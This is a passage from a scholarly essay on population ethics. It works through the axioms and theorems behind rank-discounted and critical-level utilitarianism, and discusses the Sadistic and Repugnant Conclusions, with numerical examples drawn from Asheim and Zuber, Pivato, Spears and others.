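If the first planner creates the person at 0, the second will ignore that person and choose the one at 6. If the first planner creates the person at −1, the second will choose the three people at 5, because that makes the average 3.5 instead of 2.5. The first planner foresees this and creates the person at −1, because an average of 3.5 is better than the average of 3 for people at 0 and 6. Both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome.

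Pivato favours the last response, which treats unknown lives like any other uncertainty. Suppose we must choose between (2, 10) and (4, 5), and there may once have been a person at 4.5. By expected value, (4, 5) is better if the probability that this person existed is above 40%. So an archaeological discovery can still change which policy we should choose, as it could under the third response, but here the unknown person is relevant from the start and the discovery is new evidence. This won't satisfy someone who finds it absurd that the Achaemenids matter at all.

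Pivato suggests reducing the dependence on such evidence by treating different ranks as similarly as possible and favouring the worse off through a concave function of welfare instead. The more a theory does this, the closer it comes to prioritarianism, which doesn't depend on ranks.

He also thinks that our ancestors pose a special problem for rank-discounting. Most people who ever lived had wretched lives by modern standards, and we don't know how many there were or exactly how wretched their lives were. But if all of them were worse off than everyone in the populations we are comparing, rank-discounting doesn't need this information, because it satisfies the worst-off condition.

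The charge does apply to rank-based theories that violate this condition, such as the one with weights of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. It also partly applies to rank-discounting, because some ancient people were better off than some people today. A single ancestor at 4.5 is enough to reverse the ranking of (2, 10) and (4, 5).

### Very large background populations

There may be a great many such lives. Tarsney and Thomas use the term "background population" for the lives that exist at the same welfare levels whatever we choose. They cite an estimate that about 100 billion humans have ever been born. If all mammals count, they estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, conservatively assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year.

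When the background population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes almost exactly as critical-level utilitarianism does with the critical level set at the background average. Adding one person at welfare w to N people with average c changes the average by (w − c)/(N + 1). When N is huge, a few more additions barely change the denominator, so the effect of adding several people is nearly the sum of the effects of adding each one alone.

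Tarsney and Thomas consider a world of ten billion people at welfare level 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever existed, average utilitarianism favours raising the existing people, however many new people we could create. Now suppose there were 100 billion past people at 0. Average utilitarianism then favours creating new people if we can create more than about 7.6 billion of them. For total utilitarianism, the threshold is about 6.7 billion.

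Number-dampened theories also come to resemble critical-level utilitarianism if their size function is increasing, concave and bounded. Several theories that subtract a penalty for inequality come to resemble prioritarianism. In practice, then, these theories may differ little from theories that satisfy full independence. This doesn't answer the objection about the Egyptians, because under average utilitarianism people like them determine the critical level.

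Rank-discounting, by contrast, approaches a form of leximin as the background population grows, with results that Tarsney and Thomas find hard to accept. Suppose β = 0.9 and welfare is untransformed. If nobody else exists, adding one person at welfare 98 and one at 1,000 is far better than adding two people at 99. But if at least 86 other people are at 100, adding the two at 99 is better.

Adding one person at 99.9 makes things worse if there are already 66 people at 100. If there are 109 people at 100, no number of additional people at 1,000 can make up for adding the person at 99.9. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and write that it "seems crazy to us". They could understand an objection to all new lives, or to lives that lower the average, but here adding a life at 99.9 is so bad only because enough slightly better lives already exist.

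These cases depend on where the background population ranks. Tarsney and Thomas consider it plausible that most background lives are those of small animals, whose lifetime welfare is close to zero because they die young. Rank-discounting lets us ignore all of them when everyone we are comparing is better off. Their other main hypothesis is that most background lives belong to advanced alien civilizations, whose welfare could be very high or very low. If many of these lives were slightly better than ours, the Snobbish Conclusion would apply to us.

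Even the small animals affect the comparison if someone we are comparing is worse off than they are, because they then rank between that person and everyone with a better life than theirs. With β = 0.9, just 200 lives in between give that person more than a billion times the weight of the next person above the animals.

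## What the five axioms imply together

For populations of equal size, the five axioms leave little open. Asheim and Zuber prove that any ranking that satisfies all five compares such populations by the value of

β·g(x[1]) + β²·g(x[2]) + … + βⁿ·g(x[n]),

where β is a positive number and g is a continuous, increasing function of welfare. Both are the same for every population size. If two people accept the five axioms but disagree about equally large populations, they must therefore disagree about how much a unit of welfare counts at different levels, which is g, or about how weights change from one rank to the next, which is β.

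This is the formula for rank-discounted utilitarianism, except that β need not be below 1. With β = 1, every rank has the same weight, and the formula gives total utilitarianism or prioritarianism, depending on g.

### Why the value is a sum over ranks

Order, continuity and the Suppes-Sen principle give a continuous value function for each population size and let us sort the members of every population from worst off to best off. The rest of the proof shows that this value is a sum with one term for each rank.

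Suppose we are comparing two populations of three people. If the person at rank 3 has the same welfare in both, then under the best-off condition we can remove that person and compare only ranks 1 and 2. If the person at rank 1 has the same welfare in both, then under the worst-off condition we can compare only ranks 2 and 3. In larger populations, we can remove people whose welfare is the same in both, one at a time, from the top or the bottom. Economists call a group of ranks separable if we can compare it on its own in this way, so any block of lowest or highest ranks is separable.

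Neither condition lets us remove a person in the middle whose welfare is the same in both populations, as in the comparison of (2, 4.5, 10) with (4, 4.5, 5). Asheim and Zuber cover this case with a theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968. If two separable groups of ranks overlap and neither contains the other, then the ranks in both groups are separable, as are the ranks in at least one group and the ranks in exactly one. Ranks 1 and 2 overlap with ranks 2 and 3, so ranks 1 and 3 are also separable. The middle person's shared welfare level therefore doesn't affect the comparison, as long as they stay in the middle. Whether they exist can still affect it, because without them the other two people would have adjacent ranks.

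Gorman's theorem is easier to believe if we think about how to calculate a population's value. Since ranks 1 and 2 are separable, we can combine them into one number and then bring in rank 3. Since ranks 2 and 3 are also separable, we can instead start with those two and then bring in rank 1. Addition works both ways, because (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Multiplication does too, but logarithms turn it into addition, and essentially no other operation works both ways. So we can rank populations by transforming the welfare at each rank with a suitable function and adding up the results.

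The standard theorems about such sums assume that each number in a list can vary independently of the others, but in a sorted list the welfare at rank 2 can't be lower than the welfare at rank 1. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, warned that earlier work had underestimated the technical problems this causes. Asheim and Zuber rely on a 1988 theorem by Udo Ebert. Pivato points out that Wakker found an error in Ebert's proof, but Wakker also proved that Ebert's result is correct.

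The axioms used so far allow each population size to have its own set of terms, but the best-off condition lets us use the same terms at every size. When we add a person at 20 to two populations of three, the newcomer's term is the same on both sides and cancels, so the first three terms of the four-person sum must also rank the three-person populations correctly. Two such sums can give the same ranking only if we can turn one into the other by multiplying every term by the same positive number and adding constants, so we can make the two sets of terms match.

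The worst-off condition relates the terms for different ranks. If we add the same worst-off person to two three-person populations, the newcomer's term again cancels, but everyone else moves up one rank. The terms for ranks 2, 3 and 4 must therefore order three-person populations in the same way as the terms for ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each rank's term is the same constant β times the term for the rank below. This step uses the worst-off condition only for populations of equal size. We can extend the formula to populations of one or two people by adding best-off people to both sides until each has at least three.

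Suppose, for example, that welfare is untransformed and we judge (4, 5) and (2, 9) equally good, so a loss of 2 at rank 1 cancels out a gain of 4 at rank 2. If we add a person at 1 to both, (1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 9) are also equally good, so the exchange rate between ranks 2 and 3 is two to one as well. The rate between ranks 1 and 3 must then be four to one, which makes (4, 4.5, 5) exactly as good as (2, 4.5, 13). The single judgement about two pairs of people therefore implies that β is ½ and settles every comparison between populations of equal size.

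### What β decides

The table gives the values of four populations, again with untransformed welfare.

| Population | β = ½ | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 4 | 11 | 34 |
| (2, 10) | 3.5 | 12 | 44 |
| (5, 5) | 3.75 | 10 | 30 |
| (4, 6) | 3.5 | 10 | 32 |

(5, 6) is better than (2, 10) if β is below ¾, and worse if β is above ¾. When β is 2, (4, 6) is better than (5, 5), although the totals are the same. The five axioms allow this preference for inequality because none of them is about how welfare should be distributed. The preference can be extreme, because when β is 2 the best-off person has more weight than everyone else combined. In a population of a million, it would then be an improvement if the best-off person gained one unit and everyone else lost one.

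A concave g makes large inequalities less attractive, but it doesn't remove the preference for small ones. If g is the square root and β is 2, (5, 5) has a value of about 13.4, more than the 12.6 for (0, 10) but less than the 13.8 for (4, 6). When two people are almost equally well off, a unit of welfare adds about the same amount to g for either of them, so the weights determine which distribution is better.

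A β below 1 also doesn't guarantee a preference for equality. Suppose each unit of welfare above 5 counts one and a half times as much as a unit below 5. With β = 0.9, (4, 6) is better than (5, 5), by about 8.87 to 8.55. With β = 0.6, (5, 5) is better, by 4.8 to 4.74. Asheim and Zuber give a sufficient condition for avoiding this problem. They take the highest possible ratio of the increase in g when one person gains welfare to the decrease in g when someone no better off loses the same amount. If β times this ratio is at most 1, a perfectly equal population is better than any population of the same size with a lower average. The ratio in this example is 1.5, so any β up to two thirds meets the condition.

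The ranking approaches leximin as β approaches 0. For example, (2, 3) is better than (1, 1,000) when β is below 1/997. As β approaches 1, the ranking approaches the one with equal weights, but it may never produce the same ties. Total utilitarianism counts (5, 5) and (4, 6) as equally good, but with untransformed welfare every β below 1 makes (5, 5) better.

### How little follows when sizes differ

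One ranking that satisfies all five axioms places every larger population above every smaller one and compares populations of the same size by total welfare. It ranks a million people in lifelong agony above 999,999 people with excellent lives.

- It is complete and transitive, because we compare sizes first and then totals.
- It satisfies continuity and the Suppes-Sen principle, because both concern populations of equal size, where only totals matter.
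- It satisfies the best-off and worst-off conditions, because adding the same person to both populations raises both sizes by one and changes both totals by the same amount.

This size-first ranking even satisfies full existence independence. So does the opposite ranking, on which a smaller population is always better. We could also break ties in size with the weighted formula instead of total welfare, using any β and g.

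The worst-off condition constrains comparisons between populations of different sizes enough to exclude average utilitarianism, but it only links one comparison to another. To settle such comparisons, we need an axiom that specifies when adding someone is neutral.

### A critical level

Asheim and Zuber's sixth axiom requires that, for some welfare level c of at least zero and some population size n, adding a person at c to any population of n people with nobody above c makes it neither better nor worse.

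The axiom is stated for only one population size, but the worst-off condition extends it to all others. Suppose c is 2 and n is 1, so (1) is exactly as good as (1, 2). Adding a person at 0 to both gives (0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), which must also be equally good. We can add as many people to the bottom as we like, or remove them if n is larger than the population we are interested in. This argument compares populations of different sizes, so it wouldn't work with Pivato's Bottom-independence, which applies only to populations of equal size.

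We can now compare any two populations in which nobody is above c by adding people at c to the smaller one until the sizes match, and then using the formula for equal sizes. For example, if c is 2, then (0.5) is just as good as (0.5, 2). With untransformed welfare, (0.5, 2) is better than (1, 1) if β is above ½, so (0.5) is also better than (1, 1). This method is equivalent to ranking populations by the sum of βʳ(g(x[r]) − g(c)).

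The size-first ranking violates the new axiom, because it counts adding anyone as an improvement. But β can still be any positive number, including 2.

### Egalitarian equivalence and weights that shrink

The seventh axiom, existence of egalitarian equivalence, applies whenever x is better than y. It requires that there be a welfare level z such that arbitrarily large populations in which everyone has welfare z are worse than x and better than y.

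Total utilitarianism violates this for the populations (2) and (1). If z is above zero, a large enough population at z has a total above 2. If z is zero or below, no population at z has a total above 1. So large populations at z don't stay between the two, whatever z is. Rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = ½ and untransformed welfare gives (2) a value of 1 and (1) a value of ½. Any population of two or more people at ¾ has a value above ½ and no higher than ¾, so it ranks between them however large it is.

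Asheim and Zuber adopt the axiom because they think adding people at one fixed welfare level shouldn't have unlimited importance. Critical-level utilitarianism gives it unlimited importance, and therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion if the critical level c is zero. If c is positive, the theory ranks enough good lives just below c as worse than terrible lives.

The axiom doesn't quite rule out the Repugnant Conclusion by itself. Asheim and Zuber describe a ranking that uses average welfare for populations with an odd number of people and total welfare for those with an even number. At odd sizes, a population with everyone at z has the value z, so we can always find a suitable level. At even sizes, enough lives barely worth living are better than any population of excellent lives. This ranking is implausible, and Spears and Stefánsson prove that the axiom excludes the Repugnant Conclusion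 given some modest further conditions.

Together with the first six axioms, egalitarian equivalence implies that β is below 1. Suppose c is 0. The population (−1) is better than (−2), and a population with everyone at z can rank between them only if z is negative, since any population at zero or above is better than (−1). Each person at z then lowers the value. If β is 1 or more, these reductions don't shrink from one rank to the next, so with enough people the population becomes worse than (−2). The total reduction can stay limited only if β is below 1. For a positive c, the same argument works with any two levels below c.

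The remaining comparisons are between populations in which some people are above c. Asheim and Zuber add the same number of very badly off people to both populations. This moves everyone else to higher ranks, where weights are small. They add enough people that each population is exactly as good as one in which everyone has the same wellbeing, at or below c.

We can apply this to (10) and (6, 6), with β = ½, c = 0 and untransformed welfare. Adding three people at −1 to each side is enough. The first population is then as good as four people at about −0.27, and the second is as good as five people at about −0.32. Nobody in these equal populations is above zero, so adding a fifth person at 0 to the four leaves that population equally good. The two populations of five have values −0.25 and −0.3125, so the first is better. By the worst-off condition, (10) is therefore better than (6, 6).

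This completes the proof that a ranking satisfies all seven axioms if and only if it is rank-discounted utilitarianism with some c ≥ 0 and some β between 0 and 1.

On this theory, the critical level can differ from c. If somebody is above c, adding a person at c makes things worse, because it moves the better-off person to a rank with less weight. With β = ½, c = 0 and untransformed welfare, the critical level is 5 if one person exists at 10, 7.5 if two people do, and 8.75 if three do. It approaches 10 as the number of people at 10 grows.

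### Many bad lives against one worse life

Spears and Stefánsson point out that egalitarian equivalence limits the badness of bad lives as well as the goodness of good ones. If we apply it to (−1) and (−2), it implies that there is some negative welfare level at which arbitrarily large populations are better than a single person at −2.

How bad this is depends on β. For c = 0 and untransformed welfare, the table shows the lowest welfare level at which a population of any size is better than one person at −2.

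| β | Any number of people at this level is better than one person at −2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 0.99 | −0.02 |

With β = 0.5, ten billion lives at −1 are therefore better than one life at −2. Average utilitarianism also implies this, as do number-dampened theories that limit the effect of size.

This is harder to accept than a limit on the value of good lives. Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion may well think that the trillionth life barely worth living adds less value than the first. But as Pivato observes, the trillionth life of terrible suffering intuitively seems to add "just as much evil to the world as the first one".

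Under the five axioms, we can't keep only the attractive half by requiring egalitarian equivalence just for lives worth living, because the formula for equal sizes uses the same β at every welfare level. If the weights shrink quickly enough to limit the value of a billion lives at 1, they also limit the badness of a billion lives at −1.

Pivato studies theories that treat good and bad lives differently. They rank good lives from the best off down and bad lives from the worst off up, with a separate function for each group. Such a theory can limit the total value of mediocre lives while counting every further life of suffering in full. But Pivato proves that no theory of this kind both avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and always favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people.

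### The alternative that makes all weights equal

Spears and Stefánsson keep the first six axioms but replace egalitarian equivalence with same-number independence, under which the ranking of two equally large groups doesn't depend on how well off a fixed number of unaffected people are. They prove that a ranking satisfies all these axioms if and only if it is critical-level utilitarian, with a critical level of at least zero and some continuous, increasing transformation of welfare.

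Given the formula for equal sizes, same-number independence implies that β is 1. Suppose one person loses and a better-off person gains, while a third person is unaffected. The gainer's weight is β times the loser's if the third person is better off than both, and β² times the loser's if the third person is between them. Same-number independence doesn't allow the third person's level of well-being to affect the ranking, so β and β² must be equal. Since β is positive, it must be 1.

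The proof then extends the formula to people above c by adding badly off people, as before. Equal weights require adding more of them. For example, with c = 0 and untransformed welfare, adding twelve people at −1 to both (10) and (6, 6) is enough. The totals become −2 and 0, so (6, 6) is better.

Full existence independence follows from these axioms, although none of them requires us to ignore a person who exists in both populations and is neither the best off nor the worst off. Spears and Stefánsson therefore think some readers will find their axioms weaker or more attractive than those in earlier derivations of the theory, which assumed full existence independence or a fixed critical level.

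| Axioms | Possible values of β | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| The five | Any positive number | The form of the ranking at each size |
| The five and a critical level | Any positive number | Also the form across sizes, if nobody is above c |
| Those six and egalitarian equivalence | Between 0 and 1 | Rank-discounted utilitarianism |
| Those six and same-number independence | 1 | Critical-level utilitarianism |

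No ranking satisfies all eight axioms, because β can't be both below 1 and equal to 1. Someone who accepts the six can limit the importance of numbers or ignore the welfare of unaffected people, but not both. The earlier arguments about Euclid and the lost colony bear on this choice. They could also reject both axioms and set β above 1, but then they would have the preference for inequality described earlier.

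### How many people to create

Asheim and Zuber compare the two theories on a simple problem from Partha Dasgupta. We have a fixed stock of goods and must decide how many people to create, sharing the goods equally among them.

Suppose there are 100 units, and a person needs one unit for a neutral life. If we create n people, each has a welfare of 100/n − 1. Let c be 0 and let g(w) = w/(w + 1), which is concave. Each person's transformed welfare is then 1 − n/100.

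| β | Best number of people | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 15.7 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 |

Asheim and Zuber show that, for a family of concave functions that includes this one, the best number of people is always lower when β is below 1 and rises with β. Average utilitarianism would create only one person, at 99.

If the stock doubles to 200 units, the best number of people under critical-level utilitarianism (β = 1) also doubles, to 100, and each still has a welfare of 1. Under rank-discounting with β = 0.9, the number rises only from 21 to 28, while each person's welfare rises from about 3.8 to 6.1. Most of the extra goods go to improving lives rather than adding people, because each additional person at a given level adds less value than the one before.

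### Pivato's version of the theorem

Pivato derives rank-discounted utilitarianism from a different set of axioms, without egalitarian equivalence or a common critical level. Pivato assumes separability at each population size, whereas Asheim and Zuber derive it, and uses Tradeoff consistency to connect populations of different sizes. Pivato also assumes that at every population size, some population is exactly as good as an empty world. Adding Bottom-independence to these axioms is supposed to leave only rank-discounted utilitarianism with β between 0 and 1.

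That range is too narrow. Total utilitarianism, which has β = 1, satisfies every axiom on Pivato's list, and so does the weighted formula with β = 2. Pivato's proof follows the same steps as the proof of an earlier result in the paper. That earlier proof shows only that the constant is positive, and Pivato remarks there that it need not be below 1. To exclude the higher values, we need something like egalitarian equivalence.

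The axioms also allow more ways of comparing populations of different sizes than Pivato's corollary suggests. One example is the earlier ranking by total welfare that subtracts 5 whenever there are three or more people. Subtracting the same number from every population of a given size doesn't affect comparisons at that size, so Bottom-independence still holds, as do the other axioms. Yet this ranking isn't rank-discounted utilitarianism for any β, because the critical level is 5 for adding a third person but 0 for adding a fourth.

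Asheim and Zuber's worst-off condition does exclude this ranking, because the condition also covers populations of different sizes, and adding a person at 3 reverses the ranking's order of (10) and (6, 6).

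## In what sense the axioms are uncontroversial

Some economists call axioms like these uncontroversial and use them as premises in further proofs. Spears and Stefánsson call order, continuity and the Suppes-Sen principle "uncontroversial in population economics". They introduce the best-off and worst-off conditions later in their paper and don't call them uncontroversial.

Other papers apply the word to slightly different lists. *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* (Franz and Spears 2020) applies it to order, same-number Pareto and the stronger continuity axiom, which also covers populations of different sizes. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson 2021) adds anonymity to those three. Both papers credit Blackorby and Donaldson's 1984 article. Anonymity, same-number Pareto and transitivity together imply the Suppes-Sen principle, so the lists differ mainly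 over continuity.

Spears and Budolfson claim only that the axioms are uncontroversial in economics. They acknowledge that philosophers have explored denying each of the four, and cite Larry Temkin on transitivity, Melinda Roberts on anonymity and Erik Carlson on continuity. They cite nobody who denies completeness or same-number Pareto.

### Nine theories and five axioms

Franz and Spears also claim that no candidate theory in the economics literature rejects their axioms. The table shows which of the five axioms each of nine theories satisfies, with continuity in its same-size form. For number-dampened utilitarianism, it covers only size functions that are not proportional to population size.

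| Theory | Order | Continuity | Suppes-Sen | Best off | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Average utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Number-dampened utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
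| Gini ranking | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Maximin | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Leximin | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Critical-range view | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Every axiom is violated by at least one theory. Leximin violates continuity, and maximin violates same-number Pareto, as Spears and Budolfson (2019) note in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*. Franz and Spears discuss maximin and a version of leximin in their paper, so their claim is true only if neither counts as a candidate theory.

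They could reply that economists study leximin without recommending it. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, for example, derives leximin from anonymity, strong Pareto, replication invariance and a principle against imposing a large loss on one person to give many people slight gains. It takes this as a sign that the requirements are too extreme in combination, and proposes a different theory. But if economists dismiss leximin partly because it isn't continuous, the absence of discontinuous candidates is no evidence for continuity. The critical-range view is harder to dismiss this way, since Amartya Sen, an economist, rejects the demand for completeness.

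The table also gives little support for separating the first three axioms from the rest. Order, continuity, the Suppes-Sen principle and the best-off condition each fail on one theory, while the worst-off condition fails on four. The best-off condition fails so rarely because it applies only to populations of equal size. These counts depend on which theories we include, though, and including other rankings in the Gini family would add failures for the best-off condition.

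### What the word could mean

None of the five axioms is uncontroversial in the sense that every theory anyone defends satisfies it. Transitivity, which is part of order, comes close, since all nine theories satisfy it. The critical-range view violates order only because it isn't complete.

An axiom might instead be uncontroversial because it is part of the framework. If we write populations as lists of welfare levels without names, we have already accepted anonymity, because we can no longer favour particular people. Spears and Stefánsson say they assume it throughout. Completeness has a similar status for anyone looking for a formula that gives each population a value. Spears and Budolfson's four axioms imply that a population's value depends only on its size and its equal-welfare equivalent. They say in their 2019 paper that every theory that has received attention in population economics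 can take this form. But leximin can't, because most unequal populations have no equal-welfare equivalent under it. A policy analyst may need a formula, but this doesn't show that the correct ranking has one.

"Uncontroversial" might also mean logically weak. Same-size continuity excludes little, and the Suppes-Sen principle leaves most pairs of large populations unranked. The best-off and worst-off conditions are much weaker than full existence independence. But together the five axioms determine the ranking at each population size except for β and g. Completeness isn't weak even by itself, since it requires every pair of populations to be ranked.

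Finally, an axiom might be evident on reflection. Same-number Pareto and transitivity seem evident to most people, though strong egalitarians disagree about Pareto. Continuity is less evident to anyone who would choose Haydn's life over the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. The best-off and worst-off conditions are an odd case, because the most obvious reason to accept them also supports full existence independence.

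Overall, the Suppes-Sen principle best deserves to be called uncontroversial. It is weak and follows from two principles that most people accept, and the framework already includes anonymity. The order axiom's transitivity requirement is also uncontroversial, but its completeness requirement is not.

### From the Sadistic Conclusion to Mere Addition

Franz and Spears use their basic axioms to connect Mere Addition with avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion. Mere Addition requires that adding people with positive welfare always gives a population at least as good as the original. A theory implies the Sadistic Conclusion if adding people with negative welfare is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare to the same population. Gustaf Arrhenius describes avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion as a "less controversial assumption" than Mere Addition. Franz and Spears prove that anyone who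 accepts their basic axioms and one further premise must accept Mere Addition to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion.

The further premise, Consistent Expansion, is that if adding some number of people at a given welfare level makes a population worse, then adding some larger number at that level makes it worse still.

The proof shows that a theory that violates Mere Addition implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = ½ and untransformed welfare illustrates each step. The example starts with a population of one person at welfare 10, which has value 5.

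1. Because Mere Addition fails, adding someone at a positive level makes some population worse. In the example, (1, 10) has a value of 3.
2. By same-number Pareto and transitivity, adding that person at 0 instead also makes the population worse. The value of (0, 10) is 2.5.
3. By Consistent Expansion, adding more people at 0 is worse still. With three of them, the value is 0.625.
4. By continuity, the ranking stays the same if we lower the one person slightly below 0 and raise the three slightly above it. Adding one person at −0.1 gives a value of 2.45, while adding three people at 0.1 gives about 0.71.

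Adding one life not worth living is therefore better than adding three lives worth living. The fourth step compares a population of two with a population of four, so it requires continuity across population sizes, which Asheim and Zuber's axiom doesn't provide.

The converse needs a different premise, Negative Expansion, which says that adding lives below zero never makes a population better. Adding good lives is then at least as good as adding nobody, which is at least as good as adding bad lives. Without this premise, the converse can fail even under the five axioms. For example, the size-first ranking satisfies all five and Mere Addition, but ranks adding two people in agony above adding one happy person.

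The result also matters for the Repugnant Conclusion. Ng proved in 1989 that a theory can't avoid it while satisfying both Mere Addition and Non-Antiegalitarianism, the principle that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size with a lower total. Given Franz and Spears's premises, we can replace Mere Addition in this theorem with the requirement to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. They think this may increase the pressure to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Walter Bossert accepts the Sadistic Conclusion instead. He points out that neither of the competing additions is attractive to someone who holds a positive critical level.

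### Which premise should a critic reject?

Consistent Expansion is the most obvious candidate for a controversial axiom, because it isn't on the list of basic axioms. Maximin violates it, since adding one person at 1 to (10) makes things worse, but adding more people at 1 doesn't make them any worse.

Sakamoto's ranking, which adds a bounded function of total welfare to the geometric mean, is a better counterexample. It satisfies all of Franz and Spears's basic axioms and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, but it violates Mere Addition. With the same bounded function as before, t/(1 + |t|), ten people at 10 have a value of about 10.99. Adding a person at 1 lowers this to 9.10, and adding a person at 0 instead lowers it to 0.99, because the geometric mean becomes zero. Adding more people at 0 after that makes no difference.

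Sakamoto also proves that this last feature is unavoidable. If a ranking is continuous across sizes and adding good lives is always at least as good as adding bad ones, then adding one person at 0 is exactly as good as adding any number of people at 0. To reject Consistent Expansion here, a critic has to say that adding one neutral life can make a population worse but adding a million more can't make it any worse. That might appeal to someone who objects to anyone at all being so badly off. But it is hard to reconcile with the thought that each life matters, so it seems better to look for the fault among the basic axioms.

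One could reject continuity. Leximin with a critical level of 5, in either of its versions, satisfies order, same-number Pareto and Consistent Expansion. It violates Mere Addition, because it ranks (10, 1) below (10). Yet it never ranks adding bad lives above adding good ones, because the population with the bad lives always has the lower welfare level at the first rank where the two populations differ. The equivalence in Franz and Spears's title therefore fails for leximin. But anyone who rejects continuity in favor of leximin must accept absolute priority for the worst off.

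Rejecting completeness has milder drawbacks. The critical-range view with a range from 0 to 5 never ranks a population as worse because good lives were added, and never ranks adding bad lives above adding good ones. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and satisfies all of Franz and Spears's premises except completeness.

However, it doesn't satisfy their condition for avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, which requires adding good lives to be at least as good as adding bad ones, rather than merely not worse. Suppose we can add to (10) either a hundred people at 1 or one person at −1. The totals are 110 and 9 at a critical level of 0, but −395 and −1 at a critical level of 5, so the view doesn't rank the two additions. Many people will find this gap hard to accept.

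Allowing gaps in the ranking doesn't make it possible to satisfy the stronger condition in general, either. Sakamoto proves, without assuming completeness, that no transitive ranking can meet it, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in a similarly strong form, be continuous across population sizes and satisfy three further conditions. The first is that equalizing welfare without changing the total never makes things worse. The second is that a perfectly equal population improves when everyone gains equally. The third is that large enough gains to existing people can make up for adding someone with welfare 0.

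*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* raises another objection to incomplete rankings, which is that it is often unclear how and why a given pair can be compared. The critical-range view has an exact rule for which pairs can be compared, but its defenders still have to explain why the range ends at 5.

A related theorem in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2022) doesn't use Consistent Expansion, which also suggests that this premise isn't the source of the problem. The theorem covers theories that rank populations where everyone has the same welfare by f(n)(a − γ), where n is the population's size, a is everyone's welfare, γ is a reference level and f never decreases as n grows. The theories must also satisfy a limit property, under which the inequality within a fixed group becomes negligible when enough people at one level join it.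 Any such theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. The limit property excludes rank-discounting, where one person at −10 never becomes negligible however many people at 0 we add. But the theorem still assumes a complete and transitive ranking, so critics of either theorem could reject completeness.

### How egalitarian equivalence excludes the Repugnant Conclusion

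Spears and Stefánsson use similar premises to prove that existence of egalitarian equivalence excludes the Repugnant Conclusion. Besides transitivity and the Suppes-Sen principle, their proof uses two conditions on populations in which everyone is equally well off.

- If enlarging such a population is an improvement, enlarging it further doesn't make it worse again.
- If everyone is at zero or below, enlarging the population never makes it better.

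Suppose a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, so that some number n of people at level 1 are better than ten people at level 10. Egalitarian equivalence then requires a level z at which arbitrarily large populations rank between these two populations.

If z is zero or below, ten people at z are worse than ten people at 10, and adding more people at z doesn't help. If z is between 0 and 1, the Repugnant Conclusion implies that some larger population at z is better than the n people at 1. This larger population is also better than n people at z, so adding people at z was an improvement, and even larger populations at z remain better than the n people at 1. If z is 1 or higher, large populations at z are better still. No value of z works, so a theory that satisfies the premises can't combine egalitarian equivalence with the Repugnant Conclusion.

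The proof uses neither completeness nor continuity, so rejecting those doesn't avoid the result. Spears and Stefánsson know of no theory in the literature that violates either condition on equal populations. Asheim and Zuber's odd-and-even ranking violates the first, because two people at 1 are better than one person at 1, but adding a third person makes things worse again. In their abstract, Spears and Stefánsson call the premises of this result "uncontroversial criteria", so there "uncontroversial" also covers conditions outside their list of three axioms.

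### Can any theory avoid every repugnant conclusion?

Spears and Budolfson argue that standard definitions of the Repugnant Conclusion are too narrow because they leave out unaffected people. Under their broader definition, a theory implies the conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives and any low positive welfare level, there is some unaffected population such that adding enough lives at the low level to it is better than adding the excellent lives.

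Average utilitarianism avoids the original conclusion but not this one. Suppose ten people are at −10 whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. The average is −0.5 if we add the ten and about −0.01 if we add the 10,000. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the 10,000 lives barely worth living above adding the ten excellent ones, whereas total utilitarianism ranks them the other way. Rank-discounting has the same problem. With β = 0.9 and a hundred unaffected people at 1,000, it ranks adding one person at 0.01 (a value of about 8,100) above adding ten people at 10 (about 3,197).

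Their main theorem goes further and allows any number of terrible lives to accompany the lives barely worth living. Of the four basic axioms, it uses only order and anonymity. The other premises are Aggregation, which is close to the limit property, and either of two conditions about zero. One is that any equal population above zero is better than any equal population below it.

Given that condition, we choose an unaffected population at −1 so large that, even with the excellent lives added, the whole is worse than an equal population at −½. If we instead add the terrible lives and enough lives slightly above zero, the whole is better, by Aggregation, than some equal population above zero. The second option is therefore better.

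Spears and Budolfson infer that no version of the Repugnant Conclusion can disqualify a theory. They assume that if the original version did, so would the version with unaffected people, which they think is too widespread to be disqualifying. This is a fair challenge to averagists, who can hardly find Parfit's example repugnant and the choice of 10,000 barely worthwhile lives acceptable. The challenge doesn't affect critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level, because on that theory unaffected people never change a ranking.

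To include such theories, Spears and Budolfson extend the conclusion again, so that the tiny benefits can go to existing people. They prove that every theory satisfying the four basic axioms and a weak preference for equality implies this extended version. Maximin and leximin also imply it, although each violates one of the four axioms. If the worst-off person gains slightly, either theory can rank creating terrible lives above creating the same number of excellent ones.

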